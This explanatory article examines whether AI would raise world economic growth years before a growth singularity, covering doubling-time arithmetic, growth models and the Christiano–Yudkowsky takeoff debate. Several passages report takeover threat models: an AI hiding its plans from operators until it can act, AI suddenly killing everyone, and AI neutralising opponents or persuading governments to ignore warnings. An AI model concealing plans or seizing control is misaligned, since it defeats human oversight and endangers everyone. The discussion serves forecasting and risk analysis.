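# Will AI Speed Up Economic Growth Years Before a Singularity, and What Data Would Show It?

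## What it means for AI to speed up growth before a singularity

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In recent years it has grown by a little over 3% a year. In some economic models where artificial intelligence (AI) takes over work from people, growth speeds up until output becomes infinite at a definite date, which economists call a singularity. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, but a real economy could follow such a model part of the way. World growth might then climb well above its usual range several years before that date, or it might stay at its current rate until the last few months.

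The timing of faster growth affects how much warning governments and workers would get. If growth rose to 8% or 10% years before the largest changes, few people would miss it in the quarterly figures from statistical offices, and parliaments would have time to rewrite tax and pension laws that assume most income comes from wages. If growth rose only at the end, those figures would look normal while there was still time to prepare, so a government that waited for them to change would act too late.

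### Growth rates, doubling times and levels

Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate become very large differences in output over time. The doubling time, which is the number of years output takes to double at a constant yearly growth rate *g*, is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*). For low rates, it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so output growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years.

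| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 9% | 8 years | 3.6 times |
| 19% | 4 years | 14 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend that forecasters first decide how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas compare this arithmetic with some well-known predictions. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10–15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written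 of 30% and beyond, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and call even that massive.

Thinking in levels of output is a good check on careless forecasts, but it cannot settle which level is right. People's sense of what is too rich to be believable comes from living with slow growth, and Moll and Imas themselves accept that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth rates in single digits. A level also doesn't tell us how the economy gets there. The world could reach ten times today's output in 15 years by growing 16.6% every year, or by growing 2% a year for ten years and then about 52% a year for five. After nine years, the data would show output about four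 times today's level on the first path, but only about 20% higher on the second.

### How fast the economy grows now

World growth figures usually come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a lending organisation of 191 countries. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) put growth at 3.3% for 2024 and forecast 3.2% for 2025. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), so a forecast error of 0.3 percentage points in a year is not unusual. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) forecast 3.0% for 2026, which the fund raised to 3.1% in October. At 3.1% a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years.

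World growth can stay close to 3% even if AI is raising it, because a war or an energy shock can cancel the effect. In October 2026 the IMF described the AI boom as offsetting the damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices, ABC News reported.

The United States grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to an IMF table that the Australian Industry Group (2026), an employers' association, reprinted. Quarterly growth varies much more. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles the figures, reports it as an annual rate, meaning how much the economy would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. Four weeks earlier, BEA had estimated the third quarter at 3.4%. Revisions can also lower an estimate. For the last quarter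 of 2025, BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), a page that collects the agency's releases, lists successive estimates of 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.5%, and a chart published in November 2026 in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows 0.2%. One strong quarter is therefore poor evidence of a trend. Even at a sustained 4.3%, the US economy would take about 16 years to double.

### Exponential growth, superexponential growth and infinity

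An economy that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) notes that income per person in the United States has grown roughly exponentially for 150 years, at about 2% a year. Over longer periods the growth rate has risen, which makes the growth superexponential. World growth took thousands of years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson calls a further rise, to more than 30%, explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of a dozen arguments for and against, uses a slightly different threshold of ten times the growth rate typical of today's richest economies.

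Superexponential growth does not always lead to infinite output. If the growth rate rose by a tenth of a percentage point each year, from 3% to 3.1% and so on, output would still be finite at every future date. A growth singularity requires stronger feedback, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to some power of output. For example, if one doubling takes 16 years, the next 8, the next 4, and each later doubling half as long as the one before, the doubling times add up to 32 years. The economy would have to double infinitely many times within those 32 years.

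*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models one possible source of such feedback. In the model, firms accumulate data, which has diminishing returns but never wears out, and capital such as machines, which does wear out. Accumulating either one alone produces only finite growth. Together they feed each other, and the model has a path on which the economy is fully automated and output becomes unbounded by some finite date. This proves that such a date exists under the model's assumptions, but it doesn't show how fast measured growth would be ten years or one year earlier.

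Nobody expects output to become infinite. Production takes energy, and Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that any steady growth in energy demand would exhaust the earth's resources surprisingly soon. They think AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year, which would shorten that time from millennia to decades. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits expansion, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually outpaces that, so even constant percentage growth in energy use must stop one day.

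Limits of this kind rule out infinite growth, but they could still allow a great deal of growth first. *Explosive growth from AI automation* criticises arguments from physical limits because they rarely quantify how much growth the limits would permit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also treats a strict singularity as physically impossible but a strong acceleration as possible. Once human input no longer holds production back, growth could approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, which the paper puts at 20–30% a year. A singularity is best read as the point where a model must break down. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* extrapolates long-run population and economic data to a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. It interprets that date as a change to a qualitatively different kind of growth, with the approach smoothed out in reality.

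### Early, late or no acceleration

Because output will never become infinite, a more practical landmark is the first year in which world output doubles. Early acceleration means that growth rises well above its recent range several years before that landmark. Late acceleration means that growth stays near its recent range until at most a year or two before it. The third hypothesis, no acceleration, is that world output never doubles in a year and growth stays roughly where it is or rises only modestly.

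The AI researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known advocate of early acceleration. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anybody builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy. His test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how growth could accelerate late without any sudden breakthrough. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part may grow steadily for years but barely affect total growth while it is small.

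How much warning this leaves depends on how fast the AI part grows, as some invented numbers show. Let AI account for 0.01% of output at the start, and let the rest of the economy grow 3% a year:

- If the AI part doubles every year, total growth is still under 5% in the ninth year. It reaches about 10% in the eleventh, 25% in the thirteenth and 53% in the fifteenth.
- If the AI part grows tenfold every year, total growth is 3.1% in the first year, 3.9% in the second, 11% in the third and 78% in the fourth. In the fifth year output more than quintuples.

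People would have several years of plainly abnormal statistics with yearly doublings, but about one with tenfold growth. The abnormal statistics come much sooner on the tenfold path, in its third year, but that path is still the one with late acceleration, because "early" and "late" describe the order and spacing of events, not calendar dates. A person could hold either view whether they expect output to double within a year in the 2030s or in the 2080s.

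The argument that AI won't accelerate growth relies on comparisons with past technologies. In 2022 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted Mohammad Bavarian's prediction that AI could raise US growth from 2–3% to more than 20% within ten years. *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022) replied that the industrial changes that began around 1870 produced an entirely different world within fifty years, with electricity and a consumer society, but without extreme growth rates. The comparison shows that daily life can change enormously while measured growth stays ordinary. It is weaker as a forecast, because electricity never replaced human labour in general, and the models that lead to a singularity assume that AI does.

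All three hypotheses concern output as statistical agencies measure it. Moll and Imas point out that GDP, the national counterpart of GWP, may miss part of what people gain from AI, so a large improvement in welfare would not by itself count as acceleration. Some of the hypotheses are also easier to test than others. Several years of strong growth would confirm early acceleration. Ordinary growth is evidence against early acceleration, and the evidence is stronger the closer the one-year doubling is supposed to be. But until the last year or two before the doubling, ordinary growth cannot distinguish late acceleration from no acceleration.

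### Productivity, income shares and substitution

Economists also use labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP) to trace where growth comes from. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a new oven lets a bakery's staff bake 120 loaves an hour instead of 100, their labour productivity rises by 20%. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If the bakery gets 5% more bread from the same ovens and hours because software plans the shifts better, TFP rises by 5%. The new oven is additional capital, so it can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. A boom in building data centres can do the same.

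The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. If owners receive $40 of every $100 of national income, the capital share is 40%.

The elasticity of substitution describes how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs, divided by the percentage change in their relative price. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using about 5% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Firms then use more computing but spend a smaller share of their budget on it. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarce input limits output. For example, a restaurant with a hundred ovens and one cook serves about as many dinners as the cook can manage. The cook is a bottleneck, a task or input that AI does not make abundant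 and that therefore limits total output. When the elasticity is above 1, firms can use more and more of whatever has become cheap, and growth can keep rising even though other inputs stay scarce.

This is why Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, called how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs the key question. He built a growth model with a singularity and checked economic data for signs that one was approaching. The tests suggested that it was not near, though they predate the AI systems behind the current boom.

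## The argument that growth must rise years in advance, and the replies

Christiano argues that growth will accelerate early because engineers can usually make a mediocre version of a machine before they can make an excellent one. If the mediocre version is worth buying, companies will sell it, and its effects will show up in output statistics before the excellent version exists.

### From slightly worse AI to the four-year test

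Christiano applies this to AI in three steps:

1. The slightly worse AI that somebody will probably build first would bring almost as much growth and military power as an incredibly intelligent one.
2. It would be worth the money. If an investor would pay a given sum for an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another investor would have paid half as much for one that could merely transform it, because six months of enormous profits would repay the cost.
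3. AI that can bring about growth of 50% a year will therefore arrive before AI that can bring about growth of 100%. Christiano expects the gap to last years, not months or decades.

He also responds to several reasons to expect a sudden jump. Companies take years to deploy today's AI, and very powerful AI might spread almost at once, but he expects AI of intermediate strength to take an intermediate time. He expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is excellent at it. He also doesn't expect output to jump when the last people leave a production process, because he thinks they will still be improving the result a little rather than holding it back.

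The four-year test turns this argument into a prediction that output will double over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, about six times the present rate. The intervals can't overlap. Otherwise every path would pass, because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year interval in which it also doubles. Christiano expects the same pattern one stage earlier, with a doubling in eight years (9% a year) before the first doubling in two (41% a year). The past mostly fits, since AI Impacts, a research group, found exceptions to the four-to-one pattern only before 3000 BC.

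Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. They call a takeoff slow if it passes the four-year test and fast if it fails, although either kind would be very fast by historical standards.

### How fast AI output can grow before the test fails

In a later reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano checked his prediction against a very simple model of an economy in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. He assumed that AI output triples every year, but the same arithmetic works for any growth rate.

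Suppose human output stays at 1 while AI output, now *a*, multiplies by *r* every year. Total output is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ra* a year later. It doubles within the year if 1 + *ra* = 2(1 + *a*), so the first one-year doubling starts when *a* = 1/(*r* − 2). Four years before that, AI output was *a*/*r*⁴, so total output grew by a factor of (1 + *a*)/(1 + *a*/*r*⁴) over those four years.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the one-year doubling starts (human output = 1) | Total growth in each of the four years before | Total output over those four years |
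|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 7%, 17%, 36%, 67% | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 33% | 1.5 times |

The result of the test changes when AI output grows by a factor of almost exactly 3 a year. If human output also grows by 3% a year, the threshold rises to about 3.2. If AI output at most doubles each year, total output never doubles within a year, because a total cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing part.

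The same arithmetic gives the length of the gap that Christiano described in 2018. If AI output triples each year, the economy's growth rate reaches 50% one year before it reaches 100%. The gap is 18 months if AI output grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, and eight months if it grows by a factor of 4. It exceeds two years only if AI output slightly more than doubles each year, so in this economy "years" of warning is optimistic even on some paths that pass the test. A government would see growth of 7% or more for longer, but only for about three years before growth reaches 100% if AI output triples each year.

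In practice, people and AI systems are imperfect substitutes and often complement each other, producing more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. For example, a translator who corrects an AI's drafts may finish more pages than the two would separately. This makes growth rise earlier, because even a small amount of AI adds a lot to what people produce.

Suppose total output is 1 + *a* + 2√*a*, where 1 is human output alone and *a* is what AI would produce on its own. The last term is the gain from humans and AI working together, and the formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2. If *a* quadruples every year, total output grows 2.7 times in the four years before the first one-year doubling, compared with 1.5 times under simple addition, so the path easily passes the test. The threshold for the yearly growth factor of *a* rises from about 3 to about 5.6. The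 formula is probably too generous, since AI that could replace only 1% of human output would raise the total by 21%, but weaker complementarity would also raise the threshold.

When complementarity is so strong that the elasticity of substitution is below 1, human work becomes a bottleneck and a one-year doubling may never happen. Formal models cover this case.

Christiano thinks complementarity is massive now and expects some of it to last, although he sees plausible arguments that full automation has advantages large enough to keep it low. One source of complementarity is that AI handles short tasks much earlier than long ones, and he gives perhaps a 30% chance that this is enough for an unambiguous pass. A commenter in the same discussion thinks complementarity is so low that forecasters can ignore it, and calls this a main point of disagreement.

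He lists other forces on both sides. Two of them slow the approach. AI research also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers would not double progress. Part of AI's recent growth also came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to scale up once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. On the other side, only a tiny share of people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems could. If developers put half of all AI work into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. Each additional AI system may also become more valuable as the systems improve, so AI's contribution to the economy could speed up even if the technology advances steadily.

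After weighing these, Christiano raised his probability that the world fails the four-year test from 30% to 40–50%. He put almost all of that on paths close to the boundary, and less than 10% on a sudden leap without much warning. Although this is a large concession about the test, it changes little about what people would experience. A path on which output grows 1.9 times in four years before doubling in one fails the test, but to the people living through it, it would look almost the same as a path on which output grows 2.1 times.

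In close cases, Christiano expects that some reasonable ways of measuring output would give a pass and others a fail, depending on how they value AI research compared with other mental work. He is most uncertain about how large AI revenue will get before AI can transform the economy. He considers a pass very likely if revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars, but if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, he thinks the result would depend heavily on how investors value AI's future.

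### Why growth might stay ordinary until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since at least 2008 that AI could go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in anything from hours to a few years. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published chat, he expects world growth to stay at 5% a year (Christiano replied that the usual rate is 3–4%) until an AI suddenly kills everybody. On Yudkowsky's view, statisticians would not record an intermediate year of 30% growth.

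Some of his reasons are institutional. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and regulators account for most of the remaining delay, so an AI that designs one in an hour would barely affect output. He thinks more house building and migration would make the world far richer, but governments restrict both, and he expects them to stop AI from building houses too. Perfect machine translation would remove only one of many barriers to trade and hiring across borders. He imagines that the company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that regulators would have approved it a few years too late. Research prototypes are also more advanced than anything on sale, and the most powerful AI would probably be a prototype.

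His other reasons concern abrupt gains in ability. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001. An engineer who measured only the quality of the reactor's parts would see a small, steady improvement from the first case to the second. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may have a similar threshold. He also expects AI to behave strategically. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would do nothing suspicious until it could hide all of them, and then it might act at once.

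Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of the dispute, illustrates how steady progress can have sudden effects. Suppose an AI's IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely within a year. In the simple economy described above, this corresponds to AI output multiplying by far more than 3 in the decisive year, even though a better measure of the technology would show nothing unusual.

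The two men argued at length about chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have most of the machinery of human brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten adds a rough comparison with AI. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and modern people are about the same share of the last 500 million years of animal evolution as one year is of AI research since 1955. If AI followed the same course, it would go from economically useless to human level in a year.

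Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, so that ability could jump when a small change happened to improve it. AI companies select for usefulness directly and would find such improvements early. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that a small design change can produce a very wide range of new abilities. Astral Codex Ten, like Christiano, gives the analogy little weight, which seems right, because one example can show that such jumps are possible but not how likely they are in an industry that is looking for them.

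On regulation, Christiano lists things that AI could help people make in large quantities, such as factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors and mining equipment. He finds it plausible that some governments would refuse to build them, but improbable that all would. This is a good answer because world growth can rise without every country or industry speeding up. If a country with a tenth of the world economy doubled its output in a year, that alone would add ten percentage points to world growth.

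On self-improvement, he answers that he thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, so AI systems would then take something like a year to become twice as good. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He argues that if a late system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have done so first.

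That reasoning assumes that many well-funded groups are already pursuing the approach that leads to very powerful AI. Yudkowsky doubts this. The Wright brothers spent very little compared with everyone working on transport, and the first atomic bomb came from one unusual project within a much larger field of military research. Even if companies spent a trillion dollars on AI, the decisive system might come from an approach few of them had tried.

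Christiano grants that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were long unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then began to. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research ever jumped from $100 billion one year to $1 trillion the next.

### What each side would accept as evidence

Near the end of their chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an observation that would favor one of their views over the other. Christiano suggested world growth of 10% in a year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a recovery from a year of recession or pandemic. He agreed that 10% growth clearly due to widespread AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own, though his view did not strictly rule it out.

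They found nothing equally clear that would favour Yudkowsky, and Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not win a bet on growth until the world was ending. Their predictions about investment could be tested earlier. Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI, probably with trillions in revenue, before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky said that his model more or less ruled this out.

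Christiano and Yudkowsky continued the argument in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 post by Christiano, and in its comments. Yudkowsky said a four-year doubling of the world economy was more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano then sketched a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10%, clearly due to automation. That is easier to reach than a four-year doubling, since four years of 10% growth raise output by only 46%. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, which would be about as clear a sign of late acceleration as could appear in the statistics.

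The bet they did record was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano said that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He lost in 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

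Counting only this bet, the result doubles the odds on Yudkowsky's general judgement relative to Christiano's. It is much weaker evidence about growth. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had warned that the bet had little to do with whether progress is smooth in heavily funded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

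### Losing control before growth rises

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raises a different objection in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is mainly concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. AI's abilities would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may depend on different abilities and follow them after different delays, so he sees no reason to expect them at the same time. He thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return comes years before growth rises, but accepts that it could also come years after.

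He describes several ways it could come first. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might be able to control a political faction but be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. Building factories and competing with established companies takes years, while a political or military takeover might be faster. Instead of taking over, an AI might only need to persuade governments to ignore the people who warn about it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves, so the technology for faster growth would exist but nobody could buy it.

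The essay claims that growth may rise late and, separately, that growth is the wrong thing to watch even if it rises early. One of Kokotajlo's scenarios shows how the second claim can be true without the first. A government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and people lose control. It is still too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so world output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This passes Christiano's test, but the warning comes after people have lost control.

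In another scenario, growth does rise late. Companies need several years to deploy each new technology, and meanwhile AI research starts to accelerate faster and faster. By the time robots and self-driving cars developed a few years earlier are common enough to affect output, far more powerful technology is ready, and growth goes from 3% to 300% a year without stopping at 30%.

A delay in deployment would not by itself make growth rise abruptly. Suppose deployment always takes three years and the output AI could produce triples yearly. When AI in laboratories could match all human output, the AI in use would add only 1/27 of that, or about 4%. Total growth over the past year would have been about 5%, including 3% from the rest of the economy. Growth would follow the same path as without the delay, but three years later, and the four-year test would give the same result. For growth to rise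 abruptly, the delay has to shrink suddenly, which could happen if new AI removed the obstacles to its own deployment or if a government released technology it had been hoarding. A constant delay therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim about what to watch but not his claim about late growth.

Christiano expects deployment times to shrink gradually, which is the natural reply to the runaway scenario. Software also reaches users much faster than steam engines or power stations did, so companies might put each generation of AI to work before the next is ready. Neither point does much to answer the argument about hoarding, because hoarding depends on what governments decide.

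Kokotajlo also cites European expansion as an example. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. In his view, other peoples had already passed their point of no return, because they could do little to reverse this. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

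A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* used population figures to dispute the claim about growth. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. World growth rates for the same periods are less certain, but they also rose, from 0.09% to 0.18% and then 0.41%. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. Sustained over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, it would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, while the usual estimates are nearer 50 times. The commenter compared this to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with observers recognising a new era only at the end.

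Kokotajlo answered that growth before 1700 could have been mistaken for noise or recovery from earlier disasters, but he conceded that the example supported his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would probably rise there first. The example now seems to show only that growth had begun to rise before the decisive events were over, and that someone looking only at world totals could easily have missed it.

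There are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a disaster, so one might still expect some extra growth first. Kokotajlo replies that faster world growth would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30% (a guess), and that AI able to do all of those could probably also do the tasks needed for one of the disasters. His reply concerns growth large enough to stand out, so useful AI could still earn a great deal of money before then. He considers the market value of the leading AI companies a significantly better guide than GWP.

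## What mathematics and history say about the approach to a singularity

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about how output would grow before a singularity. It could approach infinity along a curve that steepens for decades, or one that looks almost flat until the last year. In the simplest model with a singularity, a single parameter determines which of these happens, and several people have tried to estimate it from the history of world population and output.

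### How fast output grows before a singularity

Let output *A* grow as d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*A*^(1+φ), where *c* is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly the size of the economy feeds back into its growth rate. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *g* = *c*·*A*^φ. If φ is 0, *g* is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

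The growth rate at any date follows in three steps:

1. When *A* grows by 1%, *A*^φ grows by about φ%, so the growth rate itself rises at the rate φ*g*. In symbols, d*g*/d*t* = φ*g*².
2. This means that 1/*g* falls at a constant speed, since d(1/*g*)/d*t* = −(d*g*/d*t*)/*g*² = −φ.
3. A positive number that falls at a constant speed reaches zero on a definite date, *T*, when *g* becomes infinite. At any earlier time *t*, 1/*g* = φ(*T* − *t*), so *g* = 1/(φ(*T* − *t*)).

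The constant *c* drops out, so the growth rate depends only on φ and the time left. The table shows when growth passes various rates, in years before the singularity.

| φ | 3% | 10% | 30% | 100% | First one-year doubling begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 20 | 6.7 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 33 | 10 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 1.03 |

These are growth rates at a single moment. Growth compounds and its rate keeps rising during the year, so the first one-year doubling begins before the rate reaches 100%.

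The warning before a singularity of this kind can last decades or only months. The time between growth passing 10% and the start of the first one-year doubling is more than 16 years with φ = 0.5 and less than a year with φ = 5.

Under the same law, the economy passes Christiano's four-year test exactly when φ is 2 or less. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^φ, so the next doubling takes 1/2^φ as long. The test requires a four-year doubling to finish before a one-year doubling starts, which can happen only if each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before it. Doubling times of 16, 8 and 4 years, for example, correspond to φ = 1.

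### Why today's growth rate does not give the date

The formula also gives the time left until the singularity, which is 1/(φ*g*) years if growth is *g* today. Growth of 3% puts it about 67 years away for φ = 0.5, 33 years for φ = 1 and 7 years for φ = 5. In the last case, growth would be 3.5% after one year and 4.3% after two, which is no more than an ordinary boom.

This calculation assumes that the whole economy follows the law, and it fails badly if only a small part does. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of output and follows the law with φ = 1, while everything else grows at a steady 3% a year. If the AI part is growing at 20% a year, its singularity is five years away. Total growth is 3.02%, so applying the formula to the total would give a wait of 33 years. Total growth would be 3.4% one year before the singularity and 4.7% six months before, and would pass 10% with three months to go.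 As in Christiano's economy of people plus AI, the fast part has little effect on total growth while it is small.

The formula can also give a date that is much too soon. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes an AI that human engineers improve until it is as capable as they are, after which it improves itself. Human ability stays fixed, so at first AI grows at a constant rate. Its growth rate rises only once it begins improving itself, as with φ = 1.

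Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed, which doubles every 18 months, and assumes that people start out 100 times ahead. AI then takes ten years to catch up and another 2.2 years to reach the singularity. Anyone who ran the formula backwards at any point in those ten years would place the singularity 2.2 years away. Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration, and points out that constant growth today is compatible with almost any later curve, including one without a singularity. But if AI took over the engineering gradually, growth might start to rise before AI had fully taken over, and give some evidence of the later curve.

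### Milder and more abrupt singularities

Economists use powers of *A* because they are convenient, but feedback could take other forms. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies AI that helps build better AI. He lets the speed at which its abilities grow be any function of their current level, d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*). The time needed for a small improvement is the size of the improvement divided by *f*(*A*). A singularity occurs if all these times, from today's level up to infinity, add up to a finite number. This requires *f*(*A*) to grow slightly faster than *A*·log *A*. If *f*(*A*) equals *A*·log *A*, growth is always superexponential, but *A* is finite at every date.

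Ord contrasts *A*·(log *A*)², which leads to an unusually mild singularity, with *e*^*A*, which leads to an unusually severe one. He writes about AI's abilities, but the same functions can describe output. The next table compares them with the φ = 1 curve, with all three scaled so that growth is 3% when the singularity is 33 years away.

| Growth law *f*(*A*) | Growth passes 10% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
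| *A*·(log *A*)² | 18 years before | 11 years | 5.8 years |
| *A*² (φ = 1) | 10 years before | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| *e*^*A* | 2.9 years before | 8 months | 8 weeks |

So knowing both today's growth rate and the date of the singularity would not be enough to work out how much warning there would be.

Each round of feedback also takes time, which Ord calls the "generation time". One example is the time AI needs to help design and train its successor. Ord thinks this time probably has a minimum. If so, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and no singularity can occur however much each round adds. Growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, then settle at a fast but steady rate once they reached the minimum.

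If each round doubled output and took at least a year, growth could climb much as the formula describes until it reached 100% a year, but it could go no higher. With rounds of at least three years, growth could never exceed 26% a year.

A few periods of rising growth would not show whether a singularity was coming either, because a growth rate that rises by the same amount each period never produces one. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period cannot rule a singularity in or out unless we already know the form of *f*(*A*).

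### A smooth curve through twelve thousand years

Researchers cannot identify the curve from recent growth, so some have looked for it in much longer records. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a power law to two thousand years of population estimates. The fitted curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a day they evidently chose as a joke (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*). Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

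Roodman repeated the exercise with output instead of population. His technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), uses a series from 10,000 BC to 2019. Output in 1990 prices rises from $1.6 billion, calculated as 4 million people with a subsistence income of $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures are mainly population estimates.

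Growth in his model depends on output raised to a power, as in the formula above, with a constant rate of loss and random shocks for events such as plagues and wars. He looked for the values that make the recorded history most probable. His preferred estimate of the power, which corresponds to φ, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

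Roodman then simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019. Half of them reached infinity by 2047, a date with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. Other choices of data gave median dates from 2041 to 2073. Taken literally, the curve forecasts that growth will speed up years before the singularity. With φ = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047, growth would pass 10% in about 2029 and 30% in about 2041.

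It also has a basis in economics. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology that produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment doubles the labour, capital and skills, which is like copying the whole economy, so output doubles. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises every input from 2 to 6 and output to 36. This acceleration doesn't occur in standard growth models, where population and technology are assumed to grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model.

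Roodman, too, reads the singularity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the time inventions take to spread or the limited flow of energy from the sun. When he added to the model natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output shot upwards and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that long-run growth is unstable and could turn sharply in either direction.

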